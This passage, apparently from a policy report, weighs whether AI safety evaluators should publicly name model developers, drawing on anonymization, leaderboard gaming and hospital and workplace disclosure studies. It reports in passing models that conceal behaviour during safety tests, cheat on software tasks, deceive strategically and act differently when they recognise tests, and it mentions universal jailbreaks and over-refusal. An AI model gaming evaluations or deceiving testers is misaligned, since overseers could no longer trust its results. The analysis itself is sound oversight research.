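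Apollo's change of legal form didn't visibly affect whether it named models. It named GPT-5.2 in December 2025, before the change was announced, and GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, afterward. A customer may still worry more about conflicts of interest when an evaluator sells products.

### CAISI's named evaluations

CAISI, part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has named Chinese developers in several reports. In *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, it concluded that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. It also warned that security weaknesses and censorship could create risks for application developers, consumers and US national security.

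CAISI's findings on other Chinese models were more favorable. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on November 6, 2025, and CAISI evaluated it that month and found it the most capable model from a Chinese company at the time. CAISI judged in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when Z.ai released it in June 2026. It found the model's safeguards and security mixed.

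The GLM-5.2 assessment also names American models. CAISI found the Chinese model's overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, and its hacking abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier. Naming these models lets readers estimate how far behind the Chinese model was. An unlabeled average of American models would have been less useful because readers couldn't tell which models it included.

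The joint assessment with the UK institute covered Kimi K3's safeguards as well as its abilities. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the institutes found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive hacking or with developing exploits, which take advantage of software flaws.

### Whether foreign developers are easier to name

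CAISI's recent reports on DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, all Chinese companies, could give the impression that evaluators name foreign developers more readily than domestic partners. The three companies' models have open weights, so CAISI could test them without asking for help. The companies had also not granted CAISI early access, so a critical report carried little risk of losing it.

CAISI, however, has agreements to test unreleased models from several American developers, and its testers depend on those companies' cooperation. Callahan's *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway* reports that the US government cleared GPT-5.6 for release in June 2026 under a voluntary arrangement that included early access. Callahan attributes the evidence that the model concealed its behavior during tests to Apollo, METR and the UK institute. CAISI can report privately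 to the officials who make such decisions, so it may have less reason to publish its findings.

CAISI's predecessor named American developers when it evaluated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 with the UK institute in 2024. CAISI later used GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 as comparisons, which also shows that it has no general rule against naming American models.

However, the American models in the GLM-5.2 assessment serve mainly as comparisons to show how capable the Chinese model is, which is less uncomfortable for OpenAI or Anthropic than a report on their own weaknesses. CAISI appears to make Chinese open-weight models the named subjects of its reports more often. Its reason may be national policy, since it explicitly discusses national security and the growing use of Chinese AI.

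METR, by contrast, names both Chinese and American developers. Its three evaluations without company involvement all cover Chinese models, but its partnership reports name American developers. In the autumn of 2025, METR tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and named both. UK reports from 2026 also name Chinese and American models together.

These cases can't separate the effect of nationality from that of access, because the foreign models are mostly open and their developers mostly outside these partnerships, while the domestic models are mostly closed. A named CAISI report criticizing the safeguards of an American open-weight model would be a better test, especially if the developer had no agreement with the institute. For now, the evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that CAISI focuses its named public reports on Chinese open models, while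 METR names foreign and domestic developers alike.

### Access terms compared with institutional type

Whether an evaluator is a government body or a nonprofit explains little about how it attributes results. CAISI, a government body, and METR, a nonprofit, have both named Chinese open-weight models. Apollo kept naming models after changing its legal form. METR has published some reports that OpenAI had to approve, some without any developer's involvement, and an industry report in which companies could anonymize information.

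Access terms explain more of the variation in what readers can see. METR relied on confidential assurances when it worked with OpenAI, and accepted anonymous evidence when four companies gave it unusually deep access. It had no such agreements when it tested DeepSeek's models independently. An evaluator that receives more private information may have to withhold more, even if it names the developer.

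But access terms are a much weaker predictor of whether a report names the developer. METR's reports named OpenAI even though OpenAI could approve them. In 2024, AISI used color codes for the public models it tested, although it needed no developer's consent to test them. The number of companies in a report may matter more, since AISI's color-coded exercise and METR's Frontier Risk Report both covered several, though only METR named the participants.

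An evaluator therefore has to decide, at a minimum, whether to name the developer and how much evidence to publish with the name. The type of access mainly limits how much evidence it can publish. These conclusions come from a few organizations' published work, and confidential results could show a different pattern.

The table compares the main arrangements. "Unclear" means that the evaluator's published descriptions don't settle the point.

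| Body and work | Access route | Who may approve the text | What is named | What is withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR: GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol | Pre-release access from OpenAI | METR and OpenAI | Developer and model | Some non-public information from OpenAI |
| METR: DeepSeek and Qwen | Public models, with no company involvement | METR | Developers and models | Nothing at a developer's request |
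| METR: Frontier Risk Report | Internal models and private company information | METR, but companies could redact or anonymize their own information | Four participating companies | Private company reports and some non-public information |
| Apollo: OpenAI models | Mostly pre-release access | Apollo and OpenAI | Developer and model | Information that OpenAI considers confidential |
| Apollo: Anthropic and Meta models | Access from the developers | Unclear | Developer and model | Unclear |
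| CAISI: Chinese models | Open weights | CAISI, with no developer consent needed | Developers, models and some American comparison models | Unclear |
| AISI: May 2024 exercise | Public models | AISI | Five color codes | Developers, models and versions |

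## What an anonymized result hides and what readers lose

A code name such as "Purple" protects a developer only until someone identifies the model, which rarely requires a leak. The dates on a chart, the model's scores and a remark about its safeguards each narrow the list of candidates, and together they may leave only one.

### How clues add up

If a reader has k candidates and no reason to favor any of them, the chance of guessing correctly is 1/k and the uncertainty is log2(k) bits. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely answers, so a clue that halves the list removes one bit.

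The table below uses invented numbers. The reader starts out knowing that an unnamed model is one of 16. A chart then shows which quarter the model was released in, and only four of the 16 came out that quarter. The evaluator also describes the model's safeguards, and the description fits two of those four, or perhaps only one.

| What the reader knows | Candidates left | Chance of a correct guess | Uncertainty |
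|---|---|---|---|
| The starting list | 16 | 6.25% | 4 bits |
| Release quarter | 4 | 25% | 2 bits |
| Release quarter and safeguards, if two models fit | 2 | 50% | 1 bit |
| Release quarter and safeguards, if one model fits | 1 | 100% | 0 bits |

With two candidates left, the reader may already know the developer, because the same company may have made both.

In practice, the candidates are rarely equally likely. If the reader gave one of the four remaining models a 70% chance and the others 10% each, the best guess would be right 70% of the time instead of 25%, and the uncertainty would be about 1.4 bits instead of 2. Clues can also overlap. If all four models had the same kind of safeguard, describing it would rule out none of them.

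Rival developers can work out which model is which more easily than the public can. Each developer in AISI's May 2024 exercise presumably knew its own color. Someone who knew only which five models AISI had tested would have 120 possible ways to match names to colors, while a developer that also knew its own color would have 24.

Readers may also guess wrong about which model produced an anonymized result. If four candidates are equally likely, a guess will be wrong three times out of four. The wrongly blamed developer may suffer for it, and would have to disclose its own results to clear itself.

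### Clues in AISI's publications

AISI left names out of its 2025 trends report but kept release dates. It explained in an appendix that the time axes show when a developer first released each model, even where AISI tested a later version. On the charts that plot only the best score so far, each rise in the line marks the release date of a model that set a record. Developers announce their launches, so a reader can look for one on that date. A match would identify the model but not necessarily the version AISI tested.

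AISI gave more clues to the identity of "Model B", the better defended of the two systems in its safeguard comparison. It described both as leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, so a reader can search for pairs of models that fit. If one leading model had come out in each quarter of those two years (again an invented number), there would be 28 possible pairs, but only six would be two quarters apart. A reader could then check which of the remaining models had the publicly known weakness that AISI used against the earlier system.

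The surrounding text also hints at who made Model B. AISI mentioned methods from OpenAI and Anthropic just before the comparison, which makes those two companies more likely candidates. But AISI offered the methods only as examples, so the developer could be a third company.

Reusing labels can also mislead readers. AISI used "Model B" again in a chart about persuasion, alongside Models A and C, and didn't say whether it was the system from the safeguard comparison. A reader who assumed it was and combined the clues from both could attribute one company's results to another.

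Outsiders can use scores to narrow the list of possible models when they can run the same tests. Most of the hacking challenges in the color-coded exercise were public, and AISI had already released its testing software, so anyone could have run those challenges on likely models and looked for similar scores. For some charts in the trends report, AISI refers readers to companion papers. If one of those papers names its models, a reader may be able to match its figures to the unlabeled ones.

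### Identifying a model by its output

When an evaluator publishes a model's answers as well as its scores, the wording can help readers identify the model. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognize which of five systems (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek) had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) reports that accuracy on the same task was still 88.9% with the words in random order, and 73.1% with formatting alone. Much of the evidence therefore comes from which words a model uses, regardless of their order.

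Editing the text removes some of this evidence. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested a classifier on answers from eight models from different families, where random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The classifier identified the right model for 81% of unedited answers, and for 56% after the researchers paraphrased the answers with another AI model and removed formatting, punctuation and capital letters. With only 50 words of the edited text, its accuracy fell to between 22% and 27%.

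Accuracy also depended heavily on the type of task. In a separate test on unedited text, Modarres and colleagues identified the source of 95% of answers that made an argument or gave advice, but only 36% of answers that rewrote a text. Closely related models were also harder to tell apart. For pairs of Meta's Llama models, accuracy was 61% to 72%, where random guessing would give 50%.

These results suggest that a short, paraphrased extract reveals much less than a long transcript. But detection methods are improving. Cho and Kim (2026), in *InterPol*, trained detectors that correctly picked a particular model's answer out of a pair in 89% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model and the questions.

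An agent's actions may identify it even if an evaluator publishes none of its prose. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) describes a classifier that used only AI agents' actions on web pages. It distinguished 14 leading models with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of up to 96%. Paraphrasing a transcript wouldn't disguise the order in which an agent clicked and typed.

Laboratory results like these probably overstate how easily readers could identify an anonymized model in published safety tests. Modarres and colleagues assumed that the right model was on the list of candidates, but an unreleased model may not be. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) points out that attribution also depends on the prompt and the model's settings, and evaluators often use their own prompts and tools or test versions with weaker safeguards. If a report shows only a chart of scores, readers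 have no text from the model to analyze.

People who can question an unnamed model can identify it more easily than people who can only read about it. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), researchers asked models "Who are you?" Each model gave its own name or its developer's more than 90% of the time, though usually without the exact version.

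### What readers lose

Without a name, other researchers can't replicate a result. AISI's May 2024 hacking tests would have been fairly easy to repeat, since AISI stated that each model had three attempts at each challenge. The main missing detail was which models AISI had tested. But a researcher who reproduced the scores of the model AISI called Purple with a known model would probably have identified Purple, so an evaluator can't easily let others replicate a result and also keep the model anonymous. AISI also withholds task details for its most sensitive tests to prevent misuse, so naming the model wouldn't be enough to make those tests replicable.

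Readers also can't link results across reports. If METR finds that a named model cheats on software tasks, and AISI finds that an unnamed model is good at hacking, outsiders can't tell whether both findings are about the same model. They can't follow one developer's models over several years, or notice when two evaluators disagree about the same model.

Anonymized results keep a business from learning which systems had weak safeguards, the most practical information for choosing a supplier. Public rankings of capability are a poor substitute for the missing names, because AISI found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

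Anonymity also prevents readers from checking which models the evaluator chose. AISI warned that its trends report, which covers more than 30 systems, might not include all recent models. Without a list, readers can't tell which models are missing or whether a few companies developed most of those included. A dispute over a public leaderboard shows why the choice of models matters.

### Unnamed variants on a public leaderboard

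Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor enters a question, compares answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the names only after the vote, so that a company's reputation doesn't influence it. Developers could also enter unreleased models under aliases, and nobody had to disclose afterward who had made them.

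Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They traced many of the aliases to companies and counted 27 variants that Meta had tested before it released Llama 4, along with 10 from Google. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included the site's separate leaderboard for models that handle images. A developer could look at the scores privately and publish only the best one.

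A developer that tests several variants of a model and publishes the highest score can inflate its result even if all the variants are equally good. Each score depends on a limited number of votes and so contains some luck. The highest score has a greater expected value than the score of any one variant chosen in advance, because it reflects good luck as well as the model's real ability.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B to the real leaderboard. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated testing many variants, but reported the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

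Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and wrote that they began the study after noticing that the site showed one of their models less often than they expected.

In its reply, Arena argued that the study greatly exaggerated the problem. It said the gap between the two identical copies was ordinary statistical noise because their error ranges overlapped. It also objected that the size of the simulated gain depended on a variance the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes would add about 11 points, and that this advantage would disappear as new votes came in.

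Arena also denied favoring large companies. It wrote that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

Arena was right that the two copies' scores differed only by chance, but this doesn't answer the objection, because a developer that can choose between scores can choose the luckier one. Each copy's score had an error range of roughly 20 points on either side. If those are 95% ranges, picking the best of 27 identical models would add about 20 points through luck alone, which is enough to pass several competitors but far less than 100. A developer would gain more by choosing among real variants, because they differ in quality, though part of that gain would reflect a better model.

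Arena has since changed its rules, though it still lets developers test several variants privately. By September 2025, it was marking the score of any model tested under an alias as preliminary until enough people had voted after the model's release (LMArena, 2025). This deals with lucky scores, but readers still don't learn how many variants a developer tried.

A name can also mislead readers if the tested model differs from the version released under that name. In April 2025, the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 Maverick entry was a model customized to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The current rules require a developer that wants a score before release to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it intends to release (Arena, 2026).

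Readers can re-identify an anonymized provider in *The Leaderboard Illusion* by comparing two versions of the paper. The abstract on the website of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, refers to "one provider" that tested 27 private variants. The April 2025 version gives the same number and names Meta.

Safety evaluators could create the same selection problem if they tested several versions of a model and published only the most favorable result. Even if they named the developer, readers would still need to know how many versions the evaluators had tested and how they chose which result to report.

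### What anonymized results still show

Anonymized results still show trends well. AISI reported that in late 2023 the most advanced models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, and more than 40% by mid-2025. But readers have to trust that AISI tested the leading models at both dates.

Anonymized results can also show the spread between the best and worst systems, if the evaluator publishes more than the top score. AISI's comparisons of safeguards are useful to a legislator even without developers' names, because they suggest that weak safeguards are due at least partly to a lack of effort rather than a limit of the technology.

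Readers lose the least from anonymization when a finding covers every system tested. AISI wrote that it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tried, so no developer whose system was tested could claim to be an exception. Customers still need to know whether AISI tested their supplier's model, because for an untested model the finding is a reason for suspicion but not a test result.

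## Whether being named makes a developer fix the problem

A developer rarely needs publicity to learn that its model has a weakness. In 2024, for example, AISI gave each developer detailed findings on its own model while hiding the names from everyone else. Naming a developer can therefore lead to a fix only by making the fix more worthwhile or more urgent.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ignoring a weakness would cost a developer $2 million in misuse and complaints, and that repairing it would cost $3 million. If the evaluator reports the weakness privately, the developer has no financial reason to act. If the evaluator publishes the developer's name, there might be a 20% chance that customers, officials or staff react in a way that costs another $10 million. The expected cost of doing nothing then rises to $4 million, so the repair becomes worthwhile. If the chance of a reaction is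 only 5%, the expected cost is $2.5 million, and the developer still has no financial reason to act.

A named developer that considers only money will generally make the repair when F < L + pD, where F is the cost of the repair, L is the cost of ignoring the weakness if it stays private, p is the chance of a costly reaction to publicity, and D is the cost of that reaction. Naming makes a difference only when F is between L and L + pD. If F is below that range, the developer would make the repair after a private report anyway, and if F is above it, the developer won't make the repair even when named. Naming also makes no difference when nobody knows how to make the repair.

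### From a name to a repair

Publicity hurts a developer only if somebody notices the result and reacts. Customers sometimes do. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017), a draft study of workplace safety, cites evidence that BP's margins and sales volumes fell in the weeks after its 2010 oil spill. But a disaster that kills 11 workers gets far more attention than a percentage in a technical report. To respond to a test result, a business that buys an AI model has to come across it, understand it, and find out whether the evaluator tested the version the business uses. It also needs an alternative. If it has built its customer service around one model, switching may cost more than putting up with the weakness.

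Journalists can take a result to people who never read safety reports, if they can explain it quickly. Officials can then question the developer, as Senator Blumenthal did after the investigation at OpenAI. The developer may prefer fixing the problem to answering the same questions again, though questions alone don't force it to.

Employees can also put pressure on a company. Johnson describes earlier research in which workers who were told about the hazards of their jobs wanted higher pay and were more likely to quit. An AI developer's staff may learn little from a published evaluation because they may already know about the weakness, but they may still be embarrassed that their friends and future employers can read about it.

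A developer under pressure can respond without fixing the problem. It can block the questions used in the test, dispute the evaluator's methods, or wait for the news coverage to end. Mehrotra, Bodenheimer and Dudley (2003) studied eleven American communities where groups of employers had published report cards on local hospitals. They found that some report cards prompted improvements, but disputes made others less effective. Employers and hospitals disagreed about what to measure, how to measure it, whether to publish the results, and whether to tie financial incentives to them.

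Finally, someone has to test the model again after the fix. Otherwise outsiders have only the developer's word that the fix works. The developer may also see less reason to fix the problem, because it will have no good way to show the improvement.

### The companies named in a face-analysis audit

The best-known AI example is Gender Shades, an audit of commercial software that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. It found that the software made more mistakes on some groups than others, and it named the companies responsible as IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company that developed Face++.

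*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports an August 2018 retest of the companies' software on the same photographs of members of parliament. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Their error rates had fallen by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points overall and by 17.7 to 30.4 points for darker-skinned women, the group with the largest improvement.

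Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not covered. Amazon's software had an error rate of 8.66% overall and 31.37% for darker-skinned women. Kairos's had rates of 6.60% and 22.50%. Both companies had much higher error rates than the three named ones, which suggests that the improvement wasn't simply the whole industry getting better at the same speed.

Naming the companies may not have caused the difference. The first audit hadn't measured Amazon or Kairos, so nobody could say how much their software had changed. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 60% a year earlier, for example, Amazon would have improved about as much as the best of the named companies. The auditors also hadn't chosen at random which companies to name, so IBM, Microsoft and Megvii may have differed from the other two in budget, customers or plans for new releases.

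The audit also gave the named companies both information about their errors and bad publicity. No companies received their results privately, so the comparison can't show whether a confidential letter would have worked as well. A commentary in Communications of the ACM describes the broader question as whether auditing can help reduce bias in the world. The follow-up is encouraging on that question, but it is weaker evidence on whether auditors need to publish names.

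The companies also knew which photographs the auditors had used in the first audit, so some of the improvement on those photographs may not have carried over to the faces customers' cameras captured.

### Public and private reports on Wisconsin hospitals

A study of hospitals in Wisconsin included a group that received its results in private. In the fall of 2001, the Alliance, a cooperative of employers that buys health care in the Madison area, published QualityCounts, a report on 24 hospitals. It rated each hospital as better than expected, as expected, or worse than expected, based on deaths and complications, adjusted for how ill the patients were. The ratings covered surgery, non-surgical care, hip and knee operations, heart care and maternity care.

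The Alliance inserted the report into the Madison newspaper, employers mailed it to their staff, and libraries handed out copies. It listed the best hospitals at the top, with a colored band, and the worst at the bottom.

In *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003) based an experiment on this report. They randomly assigned the state's other 98 general hospitals to receive either a private report on their own performance or no report. They then dropped seven hospitals with inadequate data. They give the final number as 115, although the three groups in their table add up to 111.

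About nine months after the public report came out, the researchers asked hospital leaders what they were doing to improve care. *Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005) later examined whether patients had fared better over two years. The table combines the main results.

| Measure | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of maternity improvement activities, out of 7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
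| Average number of heart care improvement activities, out of 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Hospitals with poor maternity ratings that were working to reduce bleeding after delivery | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Hospitals with poor maternity ratings that still had them two years later | 1 of 8 | About two-thirds of 15 | Slightly fewer than two-thirds of 12 |

The difference in efforts to reduce bleeding is especially striking because hospital leaders thought bleeding was a major reason for their low maternity ratings. Hospitals with private reports knew as much about their own maternity results as those in the public report, but were much less likely to act. But the groups are small. The percentages imply that about seven of eight publicly rated hospitals were working to reduce bleeding, compared with four of 15 in the private group and one of 11 in the group with no report.

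The three groups of hospitals differed only in the areas that the report had measured. Public reporting didn't make hospitals more active in general, and all three groups put most of their effort into the same things, such as pain control and preventing falls.

Hibbard and colleagues examined 2,234 hospital stays among people insured through the Alliance's members and found no shift toward better-rated hospitals in the year after publication. Over two years, only 10% of the people who had come across the report said they had used it to choose or recommend a hospital. But almost half had talked to someone about it, and 46% could still correctly name a poorly rated hospital, compared with 40% of respondents before publication.

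Leaders of poorly rated hospitals had expected the report to damage their public image but not their market share. Reputation therefore seems to explain the improvements better than lost business does. An evaluator's report could likewise influence an AI developer even if few customers leave.

The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers didn't randomly choose which hospitals to name. All the publicly rated hospitals were in the Alliance's area, where employers had already been pressing for better care. They resembled the other hospitals in size and earlier performance, but may have been more ready to respond. The private reports also contained less information about how other hospitals had performed. Some of the effect of public reporting may therefore have come from hospitals seeing how they compared with others, rather than from the publicity. An evaluator could test this with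 AI developers by privately showing each one where it ranked among unnamed rivals.

One analysis by Hibbard and colleagues, which adjusted for hospital size and for how much the scores varied, was less favorable to public reporting. Hospitals with private reports improved about as much as those in the public report, and more than those with no report. The public group did better than the private group only after the researchers removed one large hospital whose rating had fallen from "as expected" to "worse than expected". The second result deserves less weight, because removing the only publicly rated hospital that got worse was bound to make public reporting look better.

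The study therefore gives fairly good evidence that naming hospitals made the worst ones work harder on the problems the report identified. It gives weaker evidence that naming improved average results more than a private report would have. Private feedback alone seems to have had some benefit.

Hibbard and colleagues thought public reporting would probably work elsewhere only under the conditions present in Wisconsin: the report reaches many people, readers can see immediately which hospitals did best and worst, and hospitals expect another public report within a year or two. The Alliance had not issued a second report by 2005, so expecting one may have been enough.

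### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The Wisconsin study measured what named hospitals did, while *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) examined how naming one company affected others nearby. In 2009, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety rules, began routinely sending press releases about serious violators to local newspapers and trade publications.

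OSHA generally issued a press release when an inspection led to penalties above $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Only about 1% of inspections led to penalties that large. OSHA never announced these cutoffs, so a company couldn't easily aim for a penalty just below them. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty was probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, except that it was more likely to appear in the news. So Johnson could compare what happened around workplaces on either side of the cutoff.

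OSHA didn't always follow its rule, so in the 2017 draft, crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only about 26 percentage points. Inspectors later found an average of 0.45 fewer violations at workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometers of a facility just above the cutoff. Johnson divided 0.45 by 0.26 to estimate the effect of a press release, which came to about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection. Workplaces near facilities just below the cutoff averaged 2.36 violations, so this was a drop of 73%.

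Safety appears to have improved, along with paperwork. Over three years, OSHA carried out 47% fewer inspections prompted by deaths or serious accidents in the areas and sectors exposed to a penalty above the cutoff. Compliance did not improve at workplaces in other sectors, even those near the named facility.

In the published paper, Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. The estimate is sensitive to the method, since the draft put it at 40 or more. By either estimate, publicity would take far fewer resources than inspections.

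The named workplaces also had fewer violations when OSHA returned, but Johnson called this evidence only suggestive because there were few repeat inspections to study. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that naming a company makes its neighbors more careful than that it makes the company itself fix the problem.

Companies seem to have improved because they feared workers' reactions. According to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary of the published paper, workplaces improved only where unions were strong. Unions made it easier for workers to use bad publicity to demand changes. Johnson also found that companies improved at least as much on other rules as on those the named facility had broken, which suggests that they were not simply learning which rules OSHA cared about.

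The finding about unions suggests that publicity about AI developers works best when someone with bargaining power cares about the result. Even without a union, a developer's engineers may have that power if rivals want to hire them. But they may not use it if they hold shares in the company or disagree with the evaluator about how serious the weakness is.

### How surgeons improved their scores

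Publicity can also push people to improve a score in harmful ways. In December 1990, New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery, in which a surgeon routes blood around blocked arteries. It added individual surgeons' rates in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992.

The states adjusted the rates for how ill patients were, but a surgeon can see things a statistician can't, such as how severe a patient's diabetes is. A surgeon worried about the rankings could therefore turn away the patients most likely to die. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) cites an earlier survey in which 63% of heart surgeons reported accepting only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of the report cards.

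Dranove and colleagues looked for signs of this in the records of elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994, comparing trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states. Bypass patients in the two states became about 4% to 5% healthier relative to those elsewhere, judging by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year.

The researchers then looked at everyone admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals have little chance to choose which of these patients arrive. This let them see what had happened to the people surgeons turned away.

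Heart attack patients who had been in the hospital the year before did worse under the report cards. Their rate of readmission for heart failure was about 2.3 percentage points higher, on a base of 9.4%, and they had more repeat heart attacks. In one version of the analysis, they were more likely to die within a year. Healthier patients had more bypass operations but gained little from them. Hospital spending rose for both groups.

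A study of bypass patients alone would have missed this. When Dranove and colleagues looked only at those patients, their one-year death rate appeared to fall by about one percentage point. Dranove and colleagues attributed the fall to surgeons operating on healthier people rather than to better surgery.

One clear benefit of the report cards was that more severely ill heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better equipped to treat them. The study covered at most the first four years of publication, and Dranove and colleagues acknowledged that hospitals might improve over a longer period, as weaker surgeons stopped operating and others invested in their skills. They argued that states could reduce the incentive to avoid sick patients by reporting on everyone with an illness instead of only those who had an operation.

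### Training toward a known test

The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that an AI developer can train its model on the questions it expects an evaluator to ask. Publishing developers' names gives them more reason to do this because more depends on the score.

An evaluator can estimate how much of an improvement is real by retesting the model on both old and new requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model complied with 30% of the harmful requests in a published set. After the developer updates it, the model complies with 5% of those requests but 22% of equally difficult new ones. The apparent improvement is 25 percentage points, but only 8 points carried over to the new requests, so the other 17 probably came from training on the old requests or blocking them.

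A developer could also lower the model's score by making it refuse too much. If an evaluator publishes only the share of dangerous chemistry questions that a model answers, the developer can train the model to avoid chemistry altogether. The result would improve, but students and researchers with harmless questions would lose help. The score would not count them, just as surgeons' scores did not count the heart patients they turned away.

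Evaluators can make this harder by also publishing how often a model refuses harmless questions, by the same reasoning that led Dranove and colleagues to propose reporting on everyone with an illness. Evaluators can also keep some questions secret, although this makes their work harder for other researchers to check.

Unlike surgical patients, models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, which complicates retesting. Apollo found that Meta's Muse Spark often appeared to do so. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, even a retest with new questions could overstate how well a fix works in ordinary use.

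Training a model toward a particular test does less direct harm than refusing to operate on a sick patient. The training itself doesn't necessarily hurt anyone, but harm comes later if customers trust the improved score or the developer neglects to fix the underlying problem.

### AI results from 2025 and 2026

Recent AI cases separate the effect of public naming from that of private feedback less clearly than the Wisconsin study does, but they show that naming a developer isn't always enough to get a problem fixed.

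Cheating by OpenAI's models is the clearest example of a problem that continued after publicity. METR reported it in GPT-5 in 2025, and METR and AISI still found it in newer OpenAI models in the summer of 2026.

OpenAI may still have reduced some kinds of cheating while newer models cheated in other ways, and the rates might have been higher without publicity. But OpenAI was known to be the developer throughout, and that was not enough to solve the problem within a year. Cheating may also be so hard to remove (a high F in the earlier formula) that publicity makes little difference.

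In 2025, AISI compared two unnamed systems' defenses against biological misuse and found the later system much harder to break. This doesn't show that private feedback is enough to make a developer fix a problem, because AISI didn't say whether one company made both systems. Even if one did, it may have improved its defenses because of its own tests or to keep up with a competitor, rather than because of AISI's findings.

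Testing before release makes it even harder to separate the effects of private feedback from those of publicity. Apollo found a high rate of strategic deception in an early version of Claude Opus 4. A developer that receives such a finding before release can still change the model, but it also knows that the evaluator may publish the finding and name the developer. If the released version behaves better, the private warning and the expected publicity may both have contributed. Readers would need results for both the early and final versions to know whether the behavior changed.

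Within months of being criticized in Singh and colleagues' study, the leaderboard company Arena also tightened its rules on models tested under aliases. But Arena disputed much of the criticism, so it may have had other reasons to change its rules.

Arena's case is weak evidence about what AI developers would do, because Arena evaluates models rather than developing them, and changing a leaderboard's rules is much easier than retraining a model.

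Developers can't fix every problem at once. According to the Commonwealth Fund, when a Wisconsin initiative published measures of the quality of physician groups' care, the groups could act on only some of the results and had to set priorities. Their performance still improved in many areas, including cholesterol control and breast cancer screening. An AI developer that receives reports on cheating, deception, hacking and jailbreaks will also have to choose, and publicity may push it to fix the most embarrassing problem rather than the most dangerous one.

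### What transfers to AI developers

Concern for reputation probably motivates AI developers as it did hospitals. Wisconsin's poorly rated hospitals acted even though they weren't losing patients, and OSHA's press releases affected companies that the agency hadn't named. A large AI developer has a reputation to protect with business customers, governments and the people it wants to hire. But it also receives so much news coverage that one evaluation may hardly affect its image, whereas QualityCounts was the first report of its kind in its region.

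The size of the effects found for OSHA's press releases can't be applied to AI developers. OSHA had the legal power to inspect and fine the companies it named. METR and Apollo have no such power, and a developer may be able to refuse them access in the future. There are also too few leading AI developers for an evaluator to repeat Johnson's study, which used many workplaces on either side of a cutoff.

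The effect of naming also depends on how evaluators present the results. QualityCounts worked in a format that made the best and worst hospitals easy to identify. METR and AISI have both published reports that avoid comparing developers. This may keep readers from drawing unfair conclusions, but it also removes much of the pressure that naming could create. When a report names four companies without showing which has the weakest safeguards, none of them has a low ranking to improve.

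Naming is most likely to help with weaknesses that developers know how to fix but haven't spent enough money on. Weak safeguards against biological misuse seem to be an example, since AISI thought differences between systems usually depended on how much effort companies had made. Naming is less promising for problems that no developer has solved. For example, publicity might persuade a company to make universal jailbreaks slower and harder to find, but it probably wouldn't lead the company to eliminate them.

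For easy repairs, a private report may be enough. A developer that can close a security hole in an afternoon has little reason to leave it open. In one of the Wisconsin analyses, hospitals that received private reports did at least somewhat better than hospitals that received none. To find out whether private feedback worked, an evaluator has to test the model again, ideally with new questions, and compare the results. If the weakness is still there, the evaluator has a better reason to publish the developer's name than it had after the first test.

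## Legal exposure from publishing a name

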